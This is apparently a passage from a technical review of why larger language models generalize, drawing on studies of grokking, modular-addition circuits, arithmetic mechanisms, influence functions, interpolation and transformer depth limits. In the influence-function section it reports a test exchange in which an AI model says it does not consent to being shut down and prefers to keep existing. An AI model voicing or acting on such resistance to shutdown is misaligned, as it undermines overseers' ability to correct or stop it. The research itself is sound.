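Allen-Zhu's experiments more closely resemble the pretraining of commercial models. The 64 runs covered standard transformers and three kinds of linear model, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. Within each size, all models trained on the same filtered web text in the same order. Allen-Zhu also tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so that a poor setting wouldn't disadvantage one design.

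Model size affected performance on the two-hop question about birth years, where the prompt contained all the facts. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did somewhat better than guessing, while those with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters stayed within five points of it. All were trained on the same data, so the strict coverage account doesn't predict this improvement, though background text removed most of it.

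The larger transformers also had more layers (24 at 1.3 billion parameters, 26 at 3 billion and 32 at 8 billion) and wider vectors, so the improvement could have come from the extra depth, the extra width or both.

The models could read a stated fact but had difficulty following the link. When the prompt stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them, every model scored at least 99%. The two-hop question takes only seven short sentences, so its length doesn't explain the difficulty. Different wordings, answer formats and attributes such as cities gave much the same results.

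Greenblatt's tests showed that much larger models can follow such links, and small transformers can learn to as well. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned an artificial multi-hop retrieval task almost perfectly when examples of it were included throughout training. The web-trained models most likely struggle because predicting ordinary web text rarely requires the skill. If so, adding training examples that require it might teach the skill with less compute than adding parameters, which had only begun to help at 8 billion.

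Those small transformers had one modification, which Allen-Zhu calls Canon layers. A Canon layer supplements attention by directly mixing each position's vector with those of the three positions before it. These layers make up less than 0.2% of a model's parameters.

The Canon layers made the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer much better at retrieving a single fact. With 4,000 tokens of background text around the birth years, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. The modified model also scored 47.0% on MMLU after one trillion tokens, more than the standard model scored after two trillion. The modification also changed how the model represents word positions, so the Canon layers may not account for all of the improvement.

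But replacing attention made retrieval less accurate. With 500 tokens of background text, transformers still retrieved the birth year at least 99.5% of the time, while the linear models' accuracy ranged from 72% to 98%. The linear models did as well as transformers on standard benchmarks, so a benchmark average would not have revealed the retrieval gap.

These comparisons support one part of the architecture account, because the network's design affected retrieval when size and training text were the same. They don't support the stronger claim that design prevented two-hop reasoning. Canon layers didn't make two-hop answers reliable, and neither did several mixtures of attention and linear layers that Allen-Zhu tried, but even a suitable design might look inadequate if the training text offers too little practice.

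### Tasks small enough to list in full

A basic disadvantage of web text for such experiments is that nobody can calculate the best score a model could achieve from it. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, made this calculation possible by using tasks with only 100 possible inputs. One task was to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum. Ootani trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on the same examples, with 12 runs per condition.

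If the training data leaves out every sum whose first digit is 3, a learner that knows nothing else about the symbol "3" can't work out what it stands for and has to guess on ten of the 30 test questions. Ootani calculated that the best possible average score was 71% with one digit withheld in this way, 43% with two and 14% with three.

None of the 144 runs significantly exceeded its limit, whatever the size of the network. This is what we should expect if the limits were calculated correctly, since adding parameters can't supply information missing from the data. The result is still a useful check on the method, and it illustrates that a gap can persist across a 4,000-fold increase in network size without any fault in the architecture.

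A second set of tasks gave each of the two inputs its own code, so the same symbol could stand for one digit in the first input and a different digit in the second. When the codes matched, networks of all three sizes learned to generalize. When it took four swaps to turn one code into the other, seven of the 12 smallest networks generalized, but only two of the middle-sized networks and none of the largest did. When it took eight, six of the smallest networks generalized and none of the others did.

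Lower learning rates and three times as much training barely helped the largest networks. A larger network has more capacity to memorize, which may have outweighed any advantage in finding a rule. This would be some evidence against a version of the algorithm account in which extra parameters always help. But it is one independent researcher's result on toy tasks, and the networks got deeper as they got larger, from two layers to 12.

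The strength of the weight-decay penalty mattered too. On plain addition with a weak penalty, the number of runs that generalized fell from 10 of 12 in the smallest networks to 8 and then 1 as size increased. With a penalty ten times stronger, all 12 runs generalized at every size. This fits Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which the penalty moves a network from memorizing towards a general procedure. Ootani didn't try a stronger penalty on the tasks with mismatched codes, so the largest networks may have failed there because the penalty was too weak, rather than because of their size.

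## Do larger models learn more general procedures?

When one of Ootani's networks generalized, its accuracy didn't reveal what it had computed. Researchers can test the algorithm account more directly by analyzing a trained network's internal parts to find the computation it performs, or by estimating which training documents influenced its answers. If larger models learn more general procedures, their internal parts should work in a wider range of contexts, and their answers should depend less on documents that happen to share a question's wording.

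### Modular addition by rotation

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *P*. On a clock, *P* is 12, so seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with *P* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted its training pairs but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking.

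In modular addition, two different numbers never give the same answer when added to the same third number, so none of the held-out pairs were within coverage. A learner that could only swap interchangeable parts would have failed on them.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the network's weights and activations. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The network first turns each number into a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle: (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. It then combines the two points using the identities

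$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

With *x* = 270° and *y* = 210°, these give (−0.5, 0.87), the point at 120°. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer by how close its angle *z* is to that point:

$$\cos(x+y-z) = \cos(x+y)\cos z + \sin(x+y)\sin z.$$

The answer 4, at 120°, scores 1. Its neighbours 3 and 5 each score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

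With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than the answers next to it. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. On the first circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 is one place from the right one, because 8 × 14 = 112, and scores 0.998. On the second, it is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

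The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. The five-circle formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the test loss. Removing the five frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The procedure formed gradually, while accuracy on held-out pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. This fits Varma and colleagues' account of two competing mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with different numbers of layers. Since a single layer was enough, a network can learn a general procedure without being large.

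### Wider networks, different procedures

The same task has other solutions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used *P* = 59 and varied the strength of attention, from a standard transformer to one that always weights every position equally. Networks with strong attention tended to add angles as described above, which the researchers call the Clock procedure. Those with weak attention tended to use another procedure, the Pizza.

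The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 7 lies at 240°, and doubling that angle gives 480°, or 120°, which is 4 o'clock. The midpoint between 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, lies at 60°, on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One Pizza network got every sum right with all its circles, but only 32.8% right when the researchers restricted it to one.

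Zhong and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the same task. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they used the Clock, so at some attention strengths, adding width changed the procedure from Clock to Pizza. Both procedures reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so the extra parameters changed which procedure the networks learned without making it more general.

Many networks used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The deeper networks' procedures are mostly unexplained, even on a task this simple. Chance also affects which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an early advantage.

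### Heuristics or a helix in ordinary addition

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and two research teams have given very different accounts of what they learn. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for neurons (single entries in the hidden vector of a feed-forward block) that affect answers to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

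They then compared the important neurons with a list of patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Of these neurons, 91% matched at least one pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that its rule favours, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest total. Suppose one rule favours results between 150 and 180 and another favours results that end in 8. Together they would leave 158, 168 and 178, and other rules would have to separate those three. The researchers report similar results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so increasing the parameter count almost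 ninefold didn't replace the heuristics with one obvious algorithm.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, and four pairs of coordinates each trace a circle, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

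To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and inserted the activations for the right one. They then repeated the test with a nine-coordinate helix that approximates those activations. The helix had about 86% of the effect of the real activations at the best layer, compared with 37% for a polynomial with nine terms.

In GPT-J, attention in layers 9–14 copies the two helices to the final position. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use a form of the Clock. But they couldn't isolate how the middle layers combine the two helices, the step that would distinguish an algorithm from a set of lookups. A model that represents every number as a helix will represent its answer as one too, however it computed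 that answer.

The two methods detect different things. Nikankin and colleagues matched individual neurons to human-defined patterns, so a procedure spread across many neurons could look like many separate rules. For example, a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 might match the pattern "the result ends in 8". Kantamneni and Tegmark's method can detect a common format for numbers but could miss narrow rules that operate on that format. The models may well use heuristics that read numbers from a helix.

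Neither description is of a perfect algorithm. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. The helix for the sum had less effect on the answer in Llama than in the other two models, even though Llama was the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different feed-forward design may explain this, and that models of other sizes may use other algorithms.

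Results from a commercial model suggest that narrow rules can be general in another way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million units called features that are easier to interpret, and then tested their conclusions by changing the original model's activations. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two pathways together gave 95.

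The feature for this rule was also active on text with no plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The rule covers only one pair of final digits, but the model uses it wherever the context requires that sum. The algorithm account predicts reusable parts like this, although the experiment doesn't show that a smaller model lacks it. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

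### Which training documents larger models draw on

Zhong and colleagues compared networks of different widths on the same task, but much of the evidence from large language models comes from models that differ, or may differ, in training data as well as size.

One way to compare models is to estimate which training documents affect their answers. Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

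$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer and *𝓛*(*z*) is the training loss on document *z*. The two gradients measure how *f* and *𝓛*(*z*) change with the weights, and *H* adjusts for the curvature of the overall loss. A document has a large influence if the weight changes that make it more predictable also make the answer more likely. An influence of 1 multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

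*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One test used an exchange in which an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with it, such as one about a government that had no right to continue existing. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew has to leave, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

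The same trend towards more abstract connections appeared in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. The influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that the models weren't simply repeating a few memorized ones.

These results fit the algorithm account, but a thematic connection between passages doesn't show that the model uses the same procedure for both. A larger model may just be better at recognizing that two differently worded passages are about the same thing, which would also help a learner that relies on swapping similar parts. If the larger models had more or different training text, that could also explain some of the trend. The method is also limited for this question because it estimates the effect of small changes around a model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, the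 groups of connected parts that carry out a computation.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the data problem by using two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models wrote out their working, so the results concern chain of thought, not reasoning in a single forward pass.

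A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, as did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The most influential documents for mathematical questions often demonstrated a method in code or formulas, but rarely contained the answer. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The drop from 55% to 30% probably reflects the larger model's more obscure factual questions rather than its size.

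The best comparison between the two sizes comes from asking both models the same 20 questions about the slope of a line. Documents showing how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The larger model's top-100 lists included fewer of these documents (8, compared with 18), but they appeared more often (51 times, compared with 38), so the larger model seems to have got more use out of each one.

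That is direct evidence that extra parameters can help a model learn a procedure from the same text, but it comes from one pair of models and one type of problem. Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents with a large influence. They think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the sample and had little influence.

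The coverage account may also explain part of the result, since the training text already contained the method. But the model still has to apply the method to new numbers, so a document that demonstrates it is not a semantic duplicate of a question about two particular points.

Developers can also train models on procedures directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on abstract, algorithm-generated data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. This first stage improved the later training at several model sizes, so general skills can improve without extra parameters.

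### Features and circuits across sizes

Another test of generality is whether a model learns a concept separately in each language or uses one representation for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in the other languages too, though the new features had to be six times as strong as usual.

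They then measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation, as a share of those active on either. If each version activated 60 features and 40 of them were the same, the overlap would be 40 out of 80, or 50%. In the middle layers, the overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French. Those pairs are more informative because English and French share an alphabet and many similar words.

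Anthropic describes this result as shared circuitry increasing with model scale. But a commercial model may differ from a smaller one in its training text as well as its size. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained with different proportions of English. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated, but the language mix affected what those representations were like. More French and Chinese text in the training data could therefore account for some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's greater overlap.

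*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar circuits across models and scales. One example is the induction head, which finds an earlier appearance of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A larger model may have little room to improve such a simple procedure.

Differences between circuits can also come from the network's design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six publicly available models. Some of the models used standard attention, while others used grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation to reduce the resources needed to run the model. The type of attention predicted the shape of a circuit better than the number of parameters did. Circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated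 in one or two heads and stayed the same across inputs, while circuits in standard-attention models of similar size were more spread out and changed with the input. A researcher who compared a small standard-attention model with a large grouped-query model could therefore mistake an effect of design for an effect of size.

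## Is interpolating between examples different from learning an algorithm?

The coverage and algorithm accounts are less opposed than they sound, because swapping interchangeable parts is itself a procedure, and a network that has a general procedure learned it from examples. There is little point in asking which account explains a closing gap unless some experiment could distinguish them.

### Almost every new input is outside the hull

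The most precise definition of interpolation is geometric. A model interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of its training inputs and extrapolates when it doesn't. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For numbers on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

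In one dimension, nearly every new input lies between training examples. Given 100 random training numbers, a new number from the same source has only a 2-in-101 chance of falling outside their range. If each input has 100 independent coordinates, the chance that all of them stay in range is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. With 1,000 coordinates, it is about two in a billion. The chance of interpolation is even lower, because a point in the convex hull of the training examples must also stay in range along every diagonal.

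Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point is almost certainly outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion from the fact that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume.

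Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but that alone doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues tested data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. For example, one number is enough to locate a point on a circle, but no point on the circle is a weighted average of the others.

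Image classifiers do well on test images outside the hull, so this kind of extrapolation is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. That is a good reason to drop the definition, but it doesn't show that classifiers have learned algorithms, because a new photograph of a cat can be outside the hull and still look very much like a training photograph. The definition is even less useful for text. If each possible token at each position has its own coordinate, set to 0 or 1, every sequence that isn't in the training set is outside the hull, whether or not it is within coverage.

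### Interpolation in a learned representation

A network may interpolate between activations instead of inputs. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, a standard image network, using random subsets of its 512 final activations. With 10 activations, 90–95% of test images were in the convex hull of the training images, but with 30, only 0–14% were. An untrained ResNet18 gave fairly similar results, so training had done little to bring test images inside the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* also reports test images outside the hull in a 64-dimensional final layer.

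A weaker version of the idea is still plausible, because a classifier's answer may depend on only a few directions among its activations, and an image can be outside the hull in directions that don't affect the answer. In Chang and colleagues' lookup tasks, interchangeable parts had similar activations, so a covered question ended up close to one from training. It is fair to say those networks interpolated to handle a new question, although they first had to learn which parts were interchangeable.

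The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition is harder to classify. It places numbers on circles, so a pair of numbers has four coordinates on any one circle, two for each number. Every pair is the same distance from the centre of this four-dimensional space, so no pair can be a weighted average of other pairs. Every held-out pair is therefore outside the hull of the training pairs, even in the network's own representation, yet the network answers nearly all of them correctly.

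In this case, the network can be described as either interpolating or learning the procedure. It interpolates along a curved surface, where the held-out pairs lie between trained ones. By finding a surface on which the answer changes smoothly from pair to pair, it has also found most of the procedure.

### Local and broad generalization

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) classifies generalization by how unfamiliar the situation is. Local generalization means handling new cases from a known distribution after seeing many examples. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs is one instance. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's developers could not have foreseen. One example is a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered.

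This distinction is more useful than the hull, but it doesn't separate interpolation from algorithms either. The modular addition network has a general procedure, but its held-out pairs came from the same task and source as its training pairs, so its success counts as local generalization. Chollet doesn't count a sorting program that has been proven correct as generalizing at all, because its developers already know it will handle every list. Conversely, a robot could conceivably make coffee in any kitchen by using a huge collection of narrow tricks.

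Chollet also warns that unlimited training data lets developers give a system skill at any given task, which makes that skill a poor measure of the system's ability to generalize. Proponents of the coverage account object to benchmark scores for a similar reason.

### Right answers without the step-by-step procedure

A network can also reach the right answers by an unexpected route. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state:

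$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

Here *σₜ* is the symbol at step *t*, *qₜ* is the state after reading it, and *δ* is the update rule. For example, suppose a light is initially off, and each 1 flips its switch while each 0 leaves it alone. The light ends up on if the string has an odd number of ones, so the switch computes parity. The obvious procedure takes 100 sequential steps for 100 symbols, and most transformers have fewer than 100 layers.

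Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They prove that for every automaton, a transformer can represent a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. The construction treats each symbol as an instruction and merges neighbouring instructions. For the string 1011, the instructions are flip, keep, flip, flip. The first two merge into "flip" and the last two into "keep". Those two results then merge into "flip", so a light that starts off ends up on. Each round halves the number of instructions, so 100 symbols need seven rounds.

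Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can count the ones by averaging over all positions, and the feed-forward block can then compute whether the count is odd.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible binary strings of that length, so they can't have memorized every string. Training supplied the correct state after every symbol, which may help explain why these networks learned parity when the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues studied failed at eight bits.

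Accuracy on parity depended on how many ones the string contained, and it fell when ones were rarer or more common than in training. This would happen if the model counted the ones and a feed-forward block had learned separately whether each count is odd or even. A random string of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 ones, and a million such strings would almost certainly include none with 80. A block trained on those strings would not have learned whether 80 is odd or even.

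Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy on both tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state, with its attention biased towards recent states.

The counting network seems to combine a general procedure, counting, with a table of which counts are odd. That is a better reason to doubt that it has learned the algorithm for parity than its lack of a step-by-step procedure, since merging instructions in pairs is also an algorithm. The algorithm account fits the counting and the coverage account fits the table. Here the training data must cover the range of counts, which a researcher who looked only at which strings were in the training set could easily miss. The evidence for counting comes mainly from the pattern of errors, because Liu and colleagues didn't fully work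 out what the trained networks compute.

### Memorized tasks against a general method

Researchers can tell two solutions apart more easily when they can write down both in advance. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of examples. The examples in each list follow one hidden rule, *y* = *w · x* plus noise, where *x* and *w* are vectors of eight numbers. The network must predict each *y* from its *x* and the examples before it. Each *w* is a separate task, and the researchers varied *M*, the number of tasks in training.

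A memorizing strategy keeps a list of the training tasks and averages them, weighting each by the probability *pᵢ* that it produced the examples. A general strategy, ridge regression, calculates *w* from the examples and needs no list:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

*X* and *y* hold the examples so far, *σ²* is the variance of the noise, and *I* is the identity matrix. The probabilities add up to one, so the memorizing strategy's estimate of *w* is always in the convex hull of the training tasks. The hull is useful for describing the estimates a strategy can produce, rather than the inputs it receives.

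With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they behaved more like ridge regression. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks moved networks just below the threshold towards memorizing and networks above it towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

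Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks midway between two training tasks, where interpolation might seem easiest. Networks trained on 32 tasks did much worse on these than ridge regression, while those trained on 32,768 matched it. Filling the space of tasks can't explain this improvement, because the number of tasks needed to fill it grows exponentially with the length of *w*. The threshold only roughly doubled each time *w* doubled in length, from eight numbers to 16 and then to 32.

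*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* treats the two strategies as competitors that training weighs by fit and complexity. After *N* training steps on *D* tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

*ΔL* measures how much better memorizing fits the training tasks, and *K_M* and *K_G* are the description lengths of the memorizing and general strategies. The researchers estimated these lengths by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. A memorizing strategy has to store every task, so *K_M* grows with *D*.

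Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general strategy. The fit term grows as training continues, so memorizing can overtake the general strategy. With its three constants *α*, *β* and *γ* fitted, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on linear regression. It describes only outputs, though, so it doesn't show that the networks contain two separate mechanisms.

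The two studies report different results above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on enough tasks kept approaching ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that networks estimating the mix of balls in an urn drifted slowly towards memorizing, even when trained on many tasks. If that drift is general, the threshold depends partly on when training stops.

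In both studies, extra parameters could favour memorizing. Raventós and colleagues found that a small transformer needed more tasks to reach the threshold when they made it deeper or wider, although widening a larger one made no difference. In the other study, wider feed-forward blocks also led to more memorizing. Memorizing and the general solution are distinct alternatives in these experiments, because they give different answers on new tasks. But the two accounts of scale have to be combined, since varied data leads models to the general solution instead of memorizing.

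### One network, many possible algorithms

When two procedures give the same answers on every input, only a network's internals could show which one it uses, and even those may not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

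The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as logic gates. When the researchers searched the network for two candidate algorithms, they found perfect matches for both.

The problem got worse with size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer possible interpretations. These networks are far smaller than any language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might not have the same problem.

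*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers match a variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, copy that part from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm passes the test on any network that solves the task.

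In practice, even networks that couldn't solve the task passed the test. One task was to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". When the researchers used a flexible matching, language models with random weights got a perfect score on the test.

A matching that makes random weights look like a working algorithm must be doing much of the computation. Allowing only linear matchings avoids the problem, and on this task linear matchings came close to a perfect score only after training. But networks may store some information in non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix as part of the evidence for this, and see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. The explanation of modular addition is less vulnerable because it used a fixed formula with five frequencies and could have failed when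 the researchers removed those frequencies.

### Four tests and how each can mislead

**Success outside coverage** rules out a learner that only swaps interchangeable parts. The modular addition network passes this test. The test requires access to the whole training set, and failure is uninformative if the data don't determine the answer, as with missing entries in a random table. A network can also pass without learning the full procedure. One that memorized 30% of all ordered pairs and learned only that order doesn't matter in addition would get about 30% of the held-out pairs right, all of them outside coverage.

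**Testing at untrained lengths** reveals that the parity shortcut relies on a table. But a network can also fail on longer inputs because it has never seen such high position numbers. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy, though not to perfection, by shifting the positions during training. Even a network that uses a correct method can run out of layers, since seven rounds of merging pairs can handle at most 128 symbols. Passing is weak evidence that a network learned an algorithm if the answer depends only on the last few symbols, and the test doesn't apply to tasks with a fixed number of inputs.

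A network shows **reuse of one component across roles** if changing that component has the predicted effect wherever the network needs its operation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 passes this test, but it covers only one entry in an addition table. A widely used component can therefore be very narrow. Some reuse is automatic because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A network with two separate copies of a lookup would fail the test even if both copies worked perfectly.

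The length of a solution's shortest description is most informative when researchers track how it grows as the task gets larger. Redhardt and colleagues did this by calculating how many neurons a general solution needs as the number of modules rises. No program can compute the length of the shortest possible description, so researchers have to use compression, which gives only an upper limit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also has to assume a simple relation between the length of a program and how hard it is for a transformer to implement. Factual knowledge needs separate treatment, because a list of a million people's spouses has no short description, even if the procedure for looking one up is simple.

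## What can a transformer of fixed depth not compute, however wide it is?

A network of fixed depth that merges its input in pairs has too few layers once the input is long enough. Some tasks, such as parity, have shortcuts that avoid this problem, so the architecture account's claim about depth must rest on a task without one. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task requires, provides a good candidate, although the argument depends on an unproved conjecture.

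### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is large enough. The class TC0 contains the tasks that circuits with threshold gates can do when their depth is fixed and their size grows polynomially with the input length *n* (like *n*² or *n*³, but not 2ⁿ).

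Parity shows how useful these gates are. One gate checks whether a string contains at least one 1, another whether it contains at least two, and so on up to *n*. A final gate adds their outputs with alternating signs:

$$[\ge 1] - [\ge 2] + [\ge 3] - [\ge 4] + \dots$$

The total is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For 10110, which has three ones, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. So two layers of gates are enough to compute parity at any input length. The weaker class AC0 allows only AND, OR and NOT gates, and it contains neither parity nor majority (deciding whether at least half the bits are ones).

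A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute a transformer's forward pass. Attention is a weighted average over positions, and threshold gates can do the sums and divisions it requires in a fixed number of steps, however many terms a sum has. The feed-forward block also takes a fixed number of steps. If one layer needed 20 steps, a 60-layer model would need 1,200, whether the prompt had ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt or a wider layer adds gates that run in parallel, so the number of steps stays the same.

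Altabaa and colleagues credit Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith with the proof that fixed-depth transformers can compute only functions in TC0. That 2022 proof covered a simplified form of attention, and later work extended it to ordinary softmax attention. TC0 is only an upper limit, and transformers with fixed numerical precision can't compute every function in it.

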